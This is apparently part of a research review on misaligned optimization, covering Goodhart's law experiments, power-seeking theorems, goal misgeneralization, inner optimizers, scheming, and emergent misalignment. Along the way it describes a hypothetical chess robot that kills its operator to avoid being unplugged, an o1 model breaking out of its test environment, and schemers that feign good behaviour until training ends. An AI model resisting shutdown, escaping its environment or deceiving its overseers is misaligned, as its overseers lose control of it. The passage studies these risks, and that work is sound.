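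### Turning up the search

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, varied search power directly in small decision problems, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and randomly generated worlds of up to 512 states. They used value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated value of each state, instead of a neural network. For each problem they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, some close to the true reward and some far from it. They optimized each proxy at increasing strength, from nearly random behaviour to the best possible policy for that proxy.

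The true reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest, the most strongly optimized policy was at least as good as any before it. These percentages depend on how the researchers generated the rewards, so we can't use them to predict how often an engineer's proxy would fail. They show that a fall is common, but far from universal, even when the method is simple and exact.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls in true reward geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward has a direction in which its total rises fastest. For example, suppose a walker's true reward is distance east, but the proxy is distance north-north-east. Walking north-north-east increases both until the walker reaches a fence running from south-east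 to north-west. Following the fence north-west still increases the proxy a little, but each step reduces the true reward. The fence represents a limit on what policies can do, and a stronger search is more likely to reach such a limit.

This picture led to a stopping rule. If the designer knows the largest possible angle between the two directions, the search can stop when further movement raises the proxy too slowly to guarantee an improvement in the true reward. In experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward. But it also stopped many searches that would have improved further, and on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem. Avoiding Goodhart's law this way can therefore lose more reward than it saves, unless a fall would be very harmful.

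Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on language models in 2022. Developers often train such models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting human preferences on a large scale is expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model as the "gold standard" in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, then optimized answers against the proxies in two ways: best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy selects one, and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

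With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score continued to rise. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized answers have moved from the original model's. The gold scores followed these curves:

- Best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for searches of up to 60,000.

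Larger proxies trained on more data gave better results. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters had little effect on the gap between proxy and gold scores. At the same proxy score, reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* had similar gold scores, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. This suggests that gradient-based training doesn't cause the decline, since best-of-*n* only chooses among finished answers. But both the language models and the judges were neural networks, so the experiment can't show whether another kind of judge would have failed in the same way.

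Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because with such errors the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy might keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping.

Heavy-tailed errors could also produce a decline, so Kwa and colleagues measured the spread of scores from two publicly available reward models. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. The researchers suggest that the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiment were probably not independent of quality, though they do not rule out heavier tails in OpenAI's own models. One of their examples shows how dependence alone can limit the benefit of search. In it, errors are normally distributed but affect only mediocre candidates, those with a true value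 between −1 and 1. These errors are large enough that the highest scores go to mediocre candidates with large positive errors. As the score required by the search rises, the true value of the candidates it selects ends up no greater than 1.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give a more severe example, in which the worst candidates get the largest errors. As the search gets stronger, the average true value falls to its minimum. Among heavy-tailed errors, it falls faster when the tail is lighter, so knowing how heavy the tail is isn't enough to predict the damage.

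### When more search is safe

The premise that objective and goal come apart at extreme scores fails if the error is small for every candidate. Suppose the score is never wrong by more than ε, and an exact solver returns the candidate *r* with the highest score, while *b* is the candidate with the highest true value. Then

*V*(*r*) ≥ *U*(*r*) − ε ≥ *U*(*b*) − ε ≥ *V*(*b*) − 2ε

Searching harder does not always make a wrong objective more harmful. If the score is never off by more than ε, the solver's choice is within 2ε of the best available, no matter how many candidates there are. If errors are unbounded but light-tailed and independent of value, the score overstates the value of the chosen candidate, but more search still helps. Omitting an attribute from the objective may also do no damage if that attribute doesn't compete with the others for resources.

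The argument assumes that the search reaches extreme candidates, which is false when the search is weak, when somebody stops it early, or when the system can bring about only a narrow range of outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless specifying the proxy took an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, under certain conditions in the same model, some proxy will improve on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, however little information the designer can supply.

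The premise that the objective is wrong is false if the objective ranks candidates as the designer would. When the set of candidates is small and fixed, leaving some things out of the objective is also harmless, as with the robot that could only clean a room or leave it.

It is hard to know which conditions apply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rejects the idea that stronger optimization always lowers true performance, and recommends validating a proxy under the same selection pressure it will face in use. Ordinary testing applies much less pressure. In the example with the scoring fault, a designer who checked 100 random candidates would find nothing wrong nine times out of ten, and would then have good reason to trust the score in a search of 10,000.

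## Why some strong optimizers are harmless

The chess engine Stockfish is stronger than any human even on old hardware, and on the best machines it can examine more than 500 million positions a second. Yet nobody guards against Stockfish, as people would have to if search power alone made an optimizer dangerous.

Stockfish's model class doesn't explain its safety either. The engine used to judge positions with a formula that experts had written by hand from chess concepts. Replacing the formula with a neural network made the engine stronger and left it as harmless as before. According to the project's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, both methods were used with the same kind of search, and the formula was about 250 Elo points weaker. By the usual Elo calculation, the stronger engine should take about 81% of the points in a match. Version 16.1 finished the change by removing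 the formula.

### Changing the engine one part at a time

Three features could explain why Stockfish is safe. Its objective is correct, since its users want it to win. It can only choose legal moves. Its model of the world includes a board and the rules of chess, but no people, computers or power cables.

If somebody reversed Stockfish's objective, as in Samuel's example of give-away checkers, the engine would try to get checkmated. It would be a misaligned optimizer with enormous search power, but its owner would only lose some games of chess. Stockfish's harmlessness therefore doesn't depend on having the correct objective.

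Suppose the engine has its usual objective but can send any message over the internet as well as making a move. Its model still contains only the board. No message changes the position in that model, so the search scores all messages equally. An arbitrary message might do damage, as the emails from GenProg's programs did, but the search would not have selected it for that effect.

That protection exists only because the engine tests its moves inside its model. Layzell's circuits used radio without having a model of it, because the search tested them in a real laboratory. If someone bred chess engines by letting them send messages during real matches and keeping the winners, messages that crashed the opponent's computer would spread. The evolved tic-tac-toe player won in much the same way, using only legal moves.

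The effects would be milder if a chess engine had a broader model but could still only make legal moves. If the model included a human opponent who panics when short of time, the search might choose a weaker move that this opponent was likely to misjudge, but the engine would still be playing chess.

Serious trouble begins when the actions and the model are both wide. The engine could then find plans such as breaking into the opponent's computer, and any plan that raised its chance of winning would score above honest play. The unchanged objective is no longer correct, because checkmate works as an objective only while users care about little except who wins. That is true of legal games of chess, but users care about much more when a program can act over the internet. In the earlier notation, *U* and *V* agreed about the candidates in a small set *C*, and widening the engine's reach added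 candidates on which they disagree.

### Why many goals favour survival and resources

Wide reach matters more if harmful plans often help with ordinary goals. In a 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would have reasons to cause harm. The robot can't play chess while it's off, so a plan that lets somebody turn it off scores badly. More energy, matter and computing power would help it play, and its goal gives no weight to the people it might hurt in getting them. It would also protect its goal from changes, because a future version with a different goal might stop playing chess.

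A later version of the argument, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), extends the example. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug the robot, the robot has a reason to kill the roboticist, since its chess goal includes no penalty for murder.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. Omohundro applied it to any sufficiently powerful system that picks actions to achieve a goal, whether it is "built from neural nets, production systems, theorem provers, genetic algorithms" or anything else.

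Stockfish already behaves this way within chess. It captures pieces and defends its own because extra pieces help it achieve checkmate, although the rules give no credit for having more of them. Its model doesn't include an off switch, so it doesn't resist being switched off. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, knows about its plug and can protect it. It also values future games. A robot that cared only about the present game would have no reason to stay on after that game ended.

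### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They assume a finite number of states and actions, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and a reward for each state. The agent follows an optimal policy, one that earns the most reward possible. They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

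POWER(*s*) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s* with discount γ, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, a shutdown state the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

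The theorem concerns what is optimal for "most" reward functions, where "most" is defined by shuffling which state gets which reward. For any reward function, the theorem compares the number of shuffles that favour one action with the number that favour another.

Suppose an agent can shut down, settle in room A or settle in room B, and that only its long-run average reward matters. The three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutting down is best in two of the six possible orders, and staying on is best in the other four. The proof uses the fact that whenever shutting down is best, swapping its reward with room A's makes room A best, so shutting down can be best in at most half of the orders. With a thousand rooms and no equal rewards, it would be best in only one in 1,001 orders.

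Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man with the usual ghosts but no score. Being caught leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open, so most reward functions favour staying alive. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli strengthened the result for a small example from at least half of the shuffles to at least three-quarters. They suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would favour dying immediately in Pac-Man.

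Like the theorem about hackable rewards, this one applies to tables as much as to neural networks. If anything, it applies better to tables, because an agent that uses a table can often find the exact optimum in a small problem, while large networks rarely do.

### Objections to applying the theorem

Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Real agents usually see only part of their surroundings, learned policies are rarely optimal, and designers try to choose good rewards. They only conjecture that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. They also give an example in which the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

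Turner later became more critical of the paper, writing on the website TurnTrout that it mistakenly treats reward as the thing a trained agent tries to get. Turner explains that reward often works more like a setting for how strongly each training example changes the network. A network rewarded for winning might therefore end up with a different goal, or with no goal at all. According to a footnote in a later version of the paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, reward only sometimes describes a trained agent's goals, and chess with a reward for victory is a case where it roughly does. The theorem is therefore most secure in closed games, where power-seeking does the least harm.

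Turner and Tadepalli's version no longer requires optimal policies or full knowledge of the current state. It relies on retargetability, meaning that changing a parameter, such as the reward, can redirect a decision procedure towards different outcomes. If most possible outcomes require staying on, most settings of the parameter will lead the procedure to stay on. This covers programs that pick the best of a few random plans or accept any plan that is good enough. Turner thinks this version might apply to realistic training, and it doesn't require a neural network either.

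The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that counting shuffled versions of an agent's values predicts its behaviour. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not the shuffled ones. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he adds that the relevant question is which systems human designers will build.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would now choose to go there. In the example with two rooms, splitting shutdown into three separate outcomes would make one of them best in three-fifths of the shuffles. This would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless, but a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, so the number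 of states was never a good guide to its choices.

This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, because the result depends on how someone divides the world into states. It is weaker against Omohundro's argument, which depends on what a particular goal requires. Thorstad also has a reply to that argument. Money would help people achieve many of their goals, but most people don't rob banks, because they have other values. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to want power strongly enough to override everything else it cared about.

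Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends instrumental convergence. Power is useful for most goals, but we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, whether a bigger budget or a faster computer gives an agent more power may depend on its goal. The prediction that agents will seek power is firmer for those with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an option that keeps every outcome available is at least as good as any other for every goal. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts little about a program with a few limited options and more about one with very wide reach.

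### Tools and agents

If an optimizer's wide reach is the problem, developers could keep that reach narrow. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky suggested building powerful AI as a tool, like Google Maps. A tool calculates which action would score best and displays the result, while an agent also carries out the action. The route finder that prints a route for a driver is a tool in this sense. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quotes his proposal at length.

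The proposal leaves the objective and the search unchanged and relies on a person to reject bad answers. That person may miss a drawback that the summary doesn't mention, and users tend to check less as they come to trust a tool. A tool can also have large effects through the people who follow its advice. When thousands of drivers follow Google Maps, they change the traffic it is meant to predict. *Tools want to become agents* argues that somebody who asks a tool for the best plan may get one that uses the AI itself as an agent, since the AI is one of the most effective resources that person has.

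Gwern's main objection is that people will choose agents because they work better. If human review takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. Similarly, in teams of humans and chess engines, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 wins increasingly came from engines exploiting the other team's human mistakes.

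Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent can always imitate a tool by taking no action, so with enough training it should do at least as well. Adding candidates to *C* can never lower the highest available *U*, but it can lower the *V* of the candidate that the optimizer picks, as it did when the chess engine got access to the internet. Gwern's argument explains why developers will want to widen an optimizer's reach, but it doesn't show that the results will be what they intended.

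Gwern also uses the word "agent" loosely in some examples. A network that decides which part of an image to examine is making a choice within a computation, which doesn't give it access to outside resources such as a bank account. A developer could allow many such internal choices and still restrict what the system can do in the world.

### How networks widened reach

Developers have not kept their systems narrow. Tarsney describes language agents, in which a user states a goal in ordinary words, a language model writes a plan, and software carries it out and revises it as results come in. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book warning about superintelligence, attributes the move towards agents to business incentives and user demand. It also mentions an incident in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment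 to fix broken tests. The website is advocacy, and one incident doesn't show how often this happens. But o1 acted on the computers around its task, which the chess engine could do only in the thought experiment.

A system can act in the real world without having wide reach. Dharna and colleagues (2026) list trained systems that have controlled the plasma in fusion reactors and optimized data centres. A plasma controller can do expensive damage, but it can only choose settings for one machine. A language agent with a web browser and permission to run code has far more options, and its training text covers passwords, off switches and the people who operate them.

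In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner no longer accepts many of the usual arguments but still worries about people building agents out of AI models and instructing them to complete large projects. Turner sees no good evidence that future language models would threaten humanity without such instructions.

Broad knowledge may also make a system safer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Dantzig's diet program lacked the knowledge to reject the vinegar. But a good answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how a system will act after heavy training on a faulty objective.

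Model class therefore matters indirectly. A symbolic planner with an equally broad description of the world and the same permissions would raise the same problem, but its programmers would have to write that description by hand. Training a large network on text supplies much of that description without anyone choosing each fact.

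## Wrong goals that come from learning

In most of the failures described so far, the score rewarded the wrong thing. A learned system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct score, because more than one goal may fit the situations it trained on.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play it from the image on the screen. The only reward was a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, so the objective matched the intended goal. But in every training level, the coin was beside the wall at the right-hand end.

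The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a learned system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

During training, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. The definition of misaligned optimization allows this tie, and more searching on the same levels could not have separated the two. Specification gaming leaves the score high, but these agents scored badly once the coin moved. A designer who happens to test the right situation will therefore see the failure in the reward.

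An agent that runs right will sometimes touch the coin by accident, which complicates the measurement. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end collected randomly placed coins in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it did not seek out coins and kept running past them.

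The agents might have been heading for the wall, which had always been next to the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which suggests that the wall was not its target. Yet the critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward, predicted the most reward when the agent was touching the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The agent and the critic had therefore learned different wrong targets from the same correct reward.

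A clumsy agent also misses coins, so to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill, the researchers compared the probability that an agent was trying to earn some reward with the probability that it was following an arbitrary rule. On a small grid, a program that went straight to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of pursuing a goal. A program that had memorized one route, and got stuck when its starting point moved, had a probability of about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

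Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the results, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In mazes, however, agents trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

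Variety also helps only if the designer knows what to vary. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of the cases they counted.

### Why a complete table is immune

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of ten squares, and the coin is always on square 10 during training. A complete lookup table has a separate entry for each combination of the agent's square and the coin's square. If the coin moves to square 3 while the agent is on square 6, the agent looks up an entry that was never trained, so it moves at random or follows whatever default a blank entry has. It fails because it hasn't learned what to do in that situation, not because it has learned a wrong goal.

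The agent can also use a formula instead of the table. It steps right if 2*a* + *bx* is positive and left if it is negative, where *x* is 1 when the coin is to the right and −1 when it is to the left. The 2 is a constant input. Both weights, *a* and *b*, start at zero, and each rewarded step to the right increases them in proportion to their inputs. In training *x* is always 1, so *a* grows to twice the size of *b*. When the coin is on the left, the formula gives 4*b* − *b* = 3*b*, which is positive, so the agent steps right, away from the coin.

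If the designer had set the constant input to ½, *a* would have grown half as fast as *b*. The formula would then give ¼*b* − *b*, which is negative, and the agent would turn towards the coin. The training data, the reward and the method are the same in both cases. The goal the agent seems to have depends on an arbitrary choice of how to represent the inputs.

Any learner that generalizes has to fill in cases it has not seen, and the training data alone cannot determine how. Even a lookup table can misgeneralize if its entries leave out part of the state. If they record only the agent's square, and the coin is always on the right during training, the table will learn to go right from every square, even when the coin is later moved. A table that records the full state avoids this problem because it learns nothing about states it hasn't visited, but that also makes it useless for a game like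 CoinRun, where almost every screen is new.

### The horses and the source tag

Fisher vectors are an older image-recognition method that summarizes the statistics of small patches of a picture and passes the summary to a classifier. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared this method with a deep neural network on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were very accurate on categories such as horses and trains.

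The researchers calculated how much each part of a picture contributed to the answer. The network relied on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, which was text unrelated to what the picture showed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher classifier could no longer recognize those pictures as horses, but the network's answers hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The accuracy test had not revealed this because the test pictures came from the same collection.

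This failure has the same cause as goal misgeneralization, though it isn't quite an example of it because a picture classifier doesn't pursue goals. The tag and the horse appeared together in training, and the classifier learned to rely on the tag because it was easier to learn.

The network did better on the horses, but that doesn't show that networks are safer. Its developers had first trained it on other images, an advantage unrelated to its model class. It also learned a shortcut of its own, which was to recognize aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of their pictures. Software added this padding to any image that wasn't square, because the network accepted only square ones, and aeroplane pictures mostly have plain blue borders. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the shortcut when they examined the network's results for all 20 categories by hand, and found it only with a program that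 sorted large numbers of its decisions into groups.

### Learned systems that search

The CoinRun agents may contain nothing more than a set of reactions, and Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't show otherwise. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is about inner optimizers, which are learned systems that themselves search. The paper defines an optimizer by the search inside it, whatever its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only the person who designed it did any searching.

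Training might produce an inner optimizer because searching is a good way to do the task. Nobody writes down its objective, which is whatever happened to work in training. For example, if every door in a set of training mazes is red, a system that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things would score the same. In a building with blue doors and red furniture, the second system would plan efficient routes to the furniture.

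The standard example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, and it produced brains that plan ahead. But people mostly plan for other things, such as food, love and comfort, and many decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues present this as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they warn that it will not stand up to intense scrutiny.

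*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) criticizes a related use of the analogy between evolution and AI training, which predicts that AI abilities will increase suddenly, as human abilities did. Nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Evolution changes only the genes, which set up the brain's learning process and determine what the brain finds rewarding. Training a neural network directly changes the weights that store what the network has learned, so training controls the result much more closely than evolution does.

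People today learned their habits in the modern world, so comparing them with their ancestors means comparing two learners with different training. The CoinRun experiment, by contrast, tested one trained agent in two settings. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them care about it, whereas a system trained on human writing will have some concept of what people want.

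These objections greatly weaken the analogy as a forecast. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for still relying on it instead of a theory that data could refute. The analogy still works as an existence proof, since a search for one thing did produce creatures that search for others. It is weaker evidence about whether other kinds of models would have the same problem as neural networks, because brains are themselves networks of neurons.

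Hubinger and colleagues suggest that optimization could in principle take place in "any sufficiently expressive learned system". The system has to be able to generate options, score them and compare the results.

| What the learner produces | Can it misgeneralize? | Can it contain a search? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete lookup table | No | No, though it can store the results of one |
| Weighted sum of features | Yes | No |
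| Short list of if-then rules | Yes | No |
| Neural network | Yes | Yes, if it is large enough |
| Computer program | Yes | Yes |

Search may arise most easily in a program, since a loop that tries options and keeps the best takes only a few lines. Researchers have built planning into networks by hand, and have trained networks with internal memory to carry out optimization methods of their own. Replacing networks with learned programs would therefore not rule out inner optimizers, although a short program would be easier to inspect.

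### A search over every program

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano examined an extreme case of this possibility with the Solomonoff prior, an idealized method of prediction that draws on every possible computer program. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its influence. The method discards programs whose output contradicts the data so far and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights. No real computer can carry out this method, but its only objective is to predict correctly, and it involves no neural network.

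*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that some short programs simulate entire universes, since simple rules can produce complicated results, and that the prior doesn't penalize these programs for running slowly. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of these universes and work out that somebody elsewhere could be using the prior to make decisions, and that events in their own universe count as one of the votes. They would then have a reason to arrange for accurate predictions until an important decision came along, and then to give a false one that served their purposes.

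The essay estimates that such a universe, with a starting pattern and a rule for reading off its output, might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify. Any program that predicts the data surrounding an important decision would need at least a million bytes, so the beings seem to add only a small proportion to its length. But the weights depend on the absolute difference in length, and ten extra bytes divide a program's weight by 2⁸⁰, or about a trillion trillion. These estimates are therefore too rough to show which programs would dominate.

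Critics have also questioned whether the beings could carry out their plan, because they would have no way to tell from inside their universe which events the program reads as output, or whether a given event prints a 0 or a 1. Defenders reply that the beings could guess the simplest ways of reading their universe and send the same message through several of them. Another objection is that simulating our world to predict it might take more resources than the influence was worth to them.

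Another objection is that a program that predicts correctly at first and incorrectly later must be longer than one that stays correct, because it has to specify when to change. The essay answers that the program only has to describe the universe that produces the beings. The beings decide when to change the predictions, so the program contains no instruction for it.

The argument is hard to test and depends on ignoring running time. A rule that also favoured fast programs would heavily penalise any that had to simulate a universe first. The argument still gives a reason to doubt that an accurate search over programs is automatically safe, since the result depends on which accurate programs the search favours.

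### Counting goals

A similar argument concerns trained networks. An inner optimizer that understood its own training might behave well during training, so that nobody would change its goal, and pursue that goal afterward. AI safety researchers call such a system a schemer. Joe Carlsmith points out in a report on the subject that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, while a system that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific one. There are "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal, training should tend to find one.

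Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), reply that the same reasoning implies that networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two numbers with up to four digits. There are 19,999 possible answers, and almost all the rules that fit the 992 examples give random answers to the remaining sums, so they would get only about one in 20,000 right. Yet networks trained on this problem learn to add.

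Some networks fit their training examples perfectly but do badly on new ones, though ordinary training doesn't find them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to behave this way. These networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%, while an ordinary network that also fit its training examples perfectly scored 98.5%. The bad networks' weights were often close to those of the good ones. Training therefore doesn't choose at random among the networks that fit, and counting those networks leaves out which ones training favours. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

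The CoinRun results partly support them. When 2% of the coins were in random places, the agents learned to go for the coin, even though countless strange policies would also have fitted the training levels.

Steven Byrnes replies in a comment on their essay that a sensible count gives simple rules more weight. Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same simple rule, so counting settings instead of rules correctly predicts that networks can add. That kind of count might still favour schemers if a simple way to build a planner leaves its goal to chance. The addition test can't rule this out, because a schemer would also get new sums right. Byrnes accepts that agents like those in CoinRun are far from able to scheme.

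*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares the dispute to an old puzzle about a random line drawn across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if the line's two ends are chosen at random, 1/2 if its midpoint is a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point anywhere inside the circle. No answer is correct until the method of choosing the line is specified. Similarly, the proportion of dangerous goals depends on how training produces goals, so a count made without that knowledge is weak evidence for either side. Thorstad's Dreamland exposed a similar weakness in counting reward functions.

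### What different searches prefer

Some theory describes what one kind of learning prefers. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use results from Bayesian statistics, in which a learner weighs every possible setting of a model by how well it fits the data. For a large number of examples *n*, the learner favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

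*nL* + λ log *n*

*L* is the solution's average error per example, and λ measures its complexity. The theory covers a class of models that includes neural networks.

Suppose a simple solution with the wrong goal has an average error 0.01 higher than a complex solution with the right one, but its complexity λ is lower by 20. With 10,000 examples, its extra errors add 100 to its total penalty and its simplicity subtracts about 184, so learning favors the wrong goal. With 100,000 examples, the errors add 1,000 and the simplicity subtracts only 230, so learning favors the right goal. The switch happens at about 20,000 examples.

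If both solutions fit the data equally well, as in CoinRun with every coin at the end, the simpler one is favored however many examples there are, and more levels of the same kind only increase its advantage. Adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere gives the wrong goal a penalty that grows with *n*. This plausibly explains why randomizing the coin's position in so few levels helped, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues only suggest that gradient descent has similar biases.

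The choice of model class can therefore change which wrong goal a system learns, or whether it learns one. A rule that can be written as a short program may need a complicated set of weights, and vice versa. The Fisher classifier and the deep network were given the same horse pictures but relied on different parts of them. Nobody has shown that any one model class reliably produces systems that learn the goals people intend.

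### Whether a trained system wants its reward

A planner pursues its stated objective because it compares plans by that objective each time it acts. A network trained by reinforcement learning may not want its reward at all, as Turner argued in criticizing the power-seeking theorem. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives the reasoning for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the weights after an action roughly as follows:

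*w* ← *w* + η*R*∇log π(*a*|*s*)

π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the network chooses action *a* in state *s*, *R* is the reward that followed, and η is again the step size. The gradient ∇ gives the direction that makes the action more likely, and the reward only determines how far the weights move in that direction. Once training stops, the reward plays no part in what the network does.

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. A planner with the objective of maximizing button presses would try to seize the button. But training has strengthened the network's habits of collecting rubbish and has never rewarded it for pressing the button. Even if the network learned what the button does, it would have no particular reason to want to press it. If the network could plan and cared about clearing up rubbish, it might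 avoid the button, because pressing it would train the network to do something else.

Table-based methods can behave differently. Value iteration repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it, until a large reward anywhere affects the choices made in every state. In Turner's analogy, the method would force a person to cross the world to take cocaine simply because it would be rewarding. A complete table can't misgeneralize its goal as the CoinRun agents did, but with enough updates it will exploit every flaw in its reward. The proofs that guarantee this assume that the method covers every state and action, which no agent could safely do in the real world.

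Turner disputes the claim that a trained system will value the reward signal itself and give up the task to get it. This argument doesn't make specification gaming any less likely. In CoastRunners, training could strengthen the boat's circling even if the boat's policy didn't value points.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that Gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The two positions are partly about different systems, since an agent that plans for reward using a model of the world pursues reward in the ordinary sense. Many capable systems combine planning with learned habits, so the distinction between a planner and a trained network won't always be clear.

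Turner has also withdrawn one of the essay's arguments, that a system would develop other goals before it had a concept of reward. Language models have usually been trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. If a model is already reasoning about how to get a high reward when it succeeds at a task, training could strengthen that reasoning along with whatever else led to the success.

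## What neural networks add

The best candidate for a failure unique to neural networks is emergent misalignment, in which training a language model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

A language model is a neural network that produces text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of mostly human writing. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, to make it a helpful assistant or teach it a particular skill.

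### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) reports that the model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

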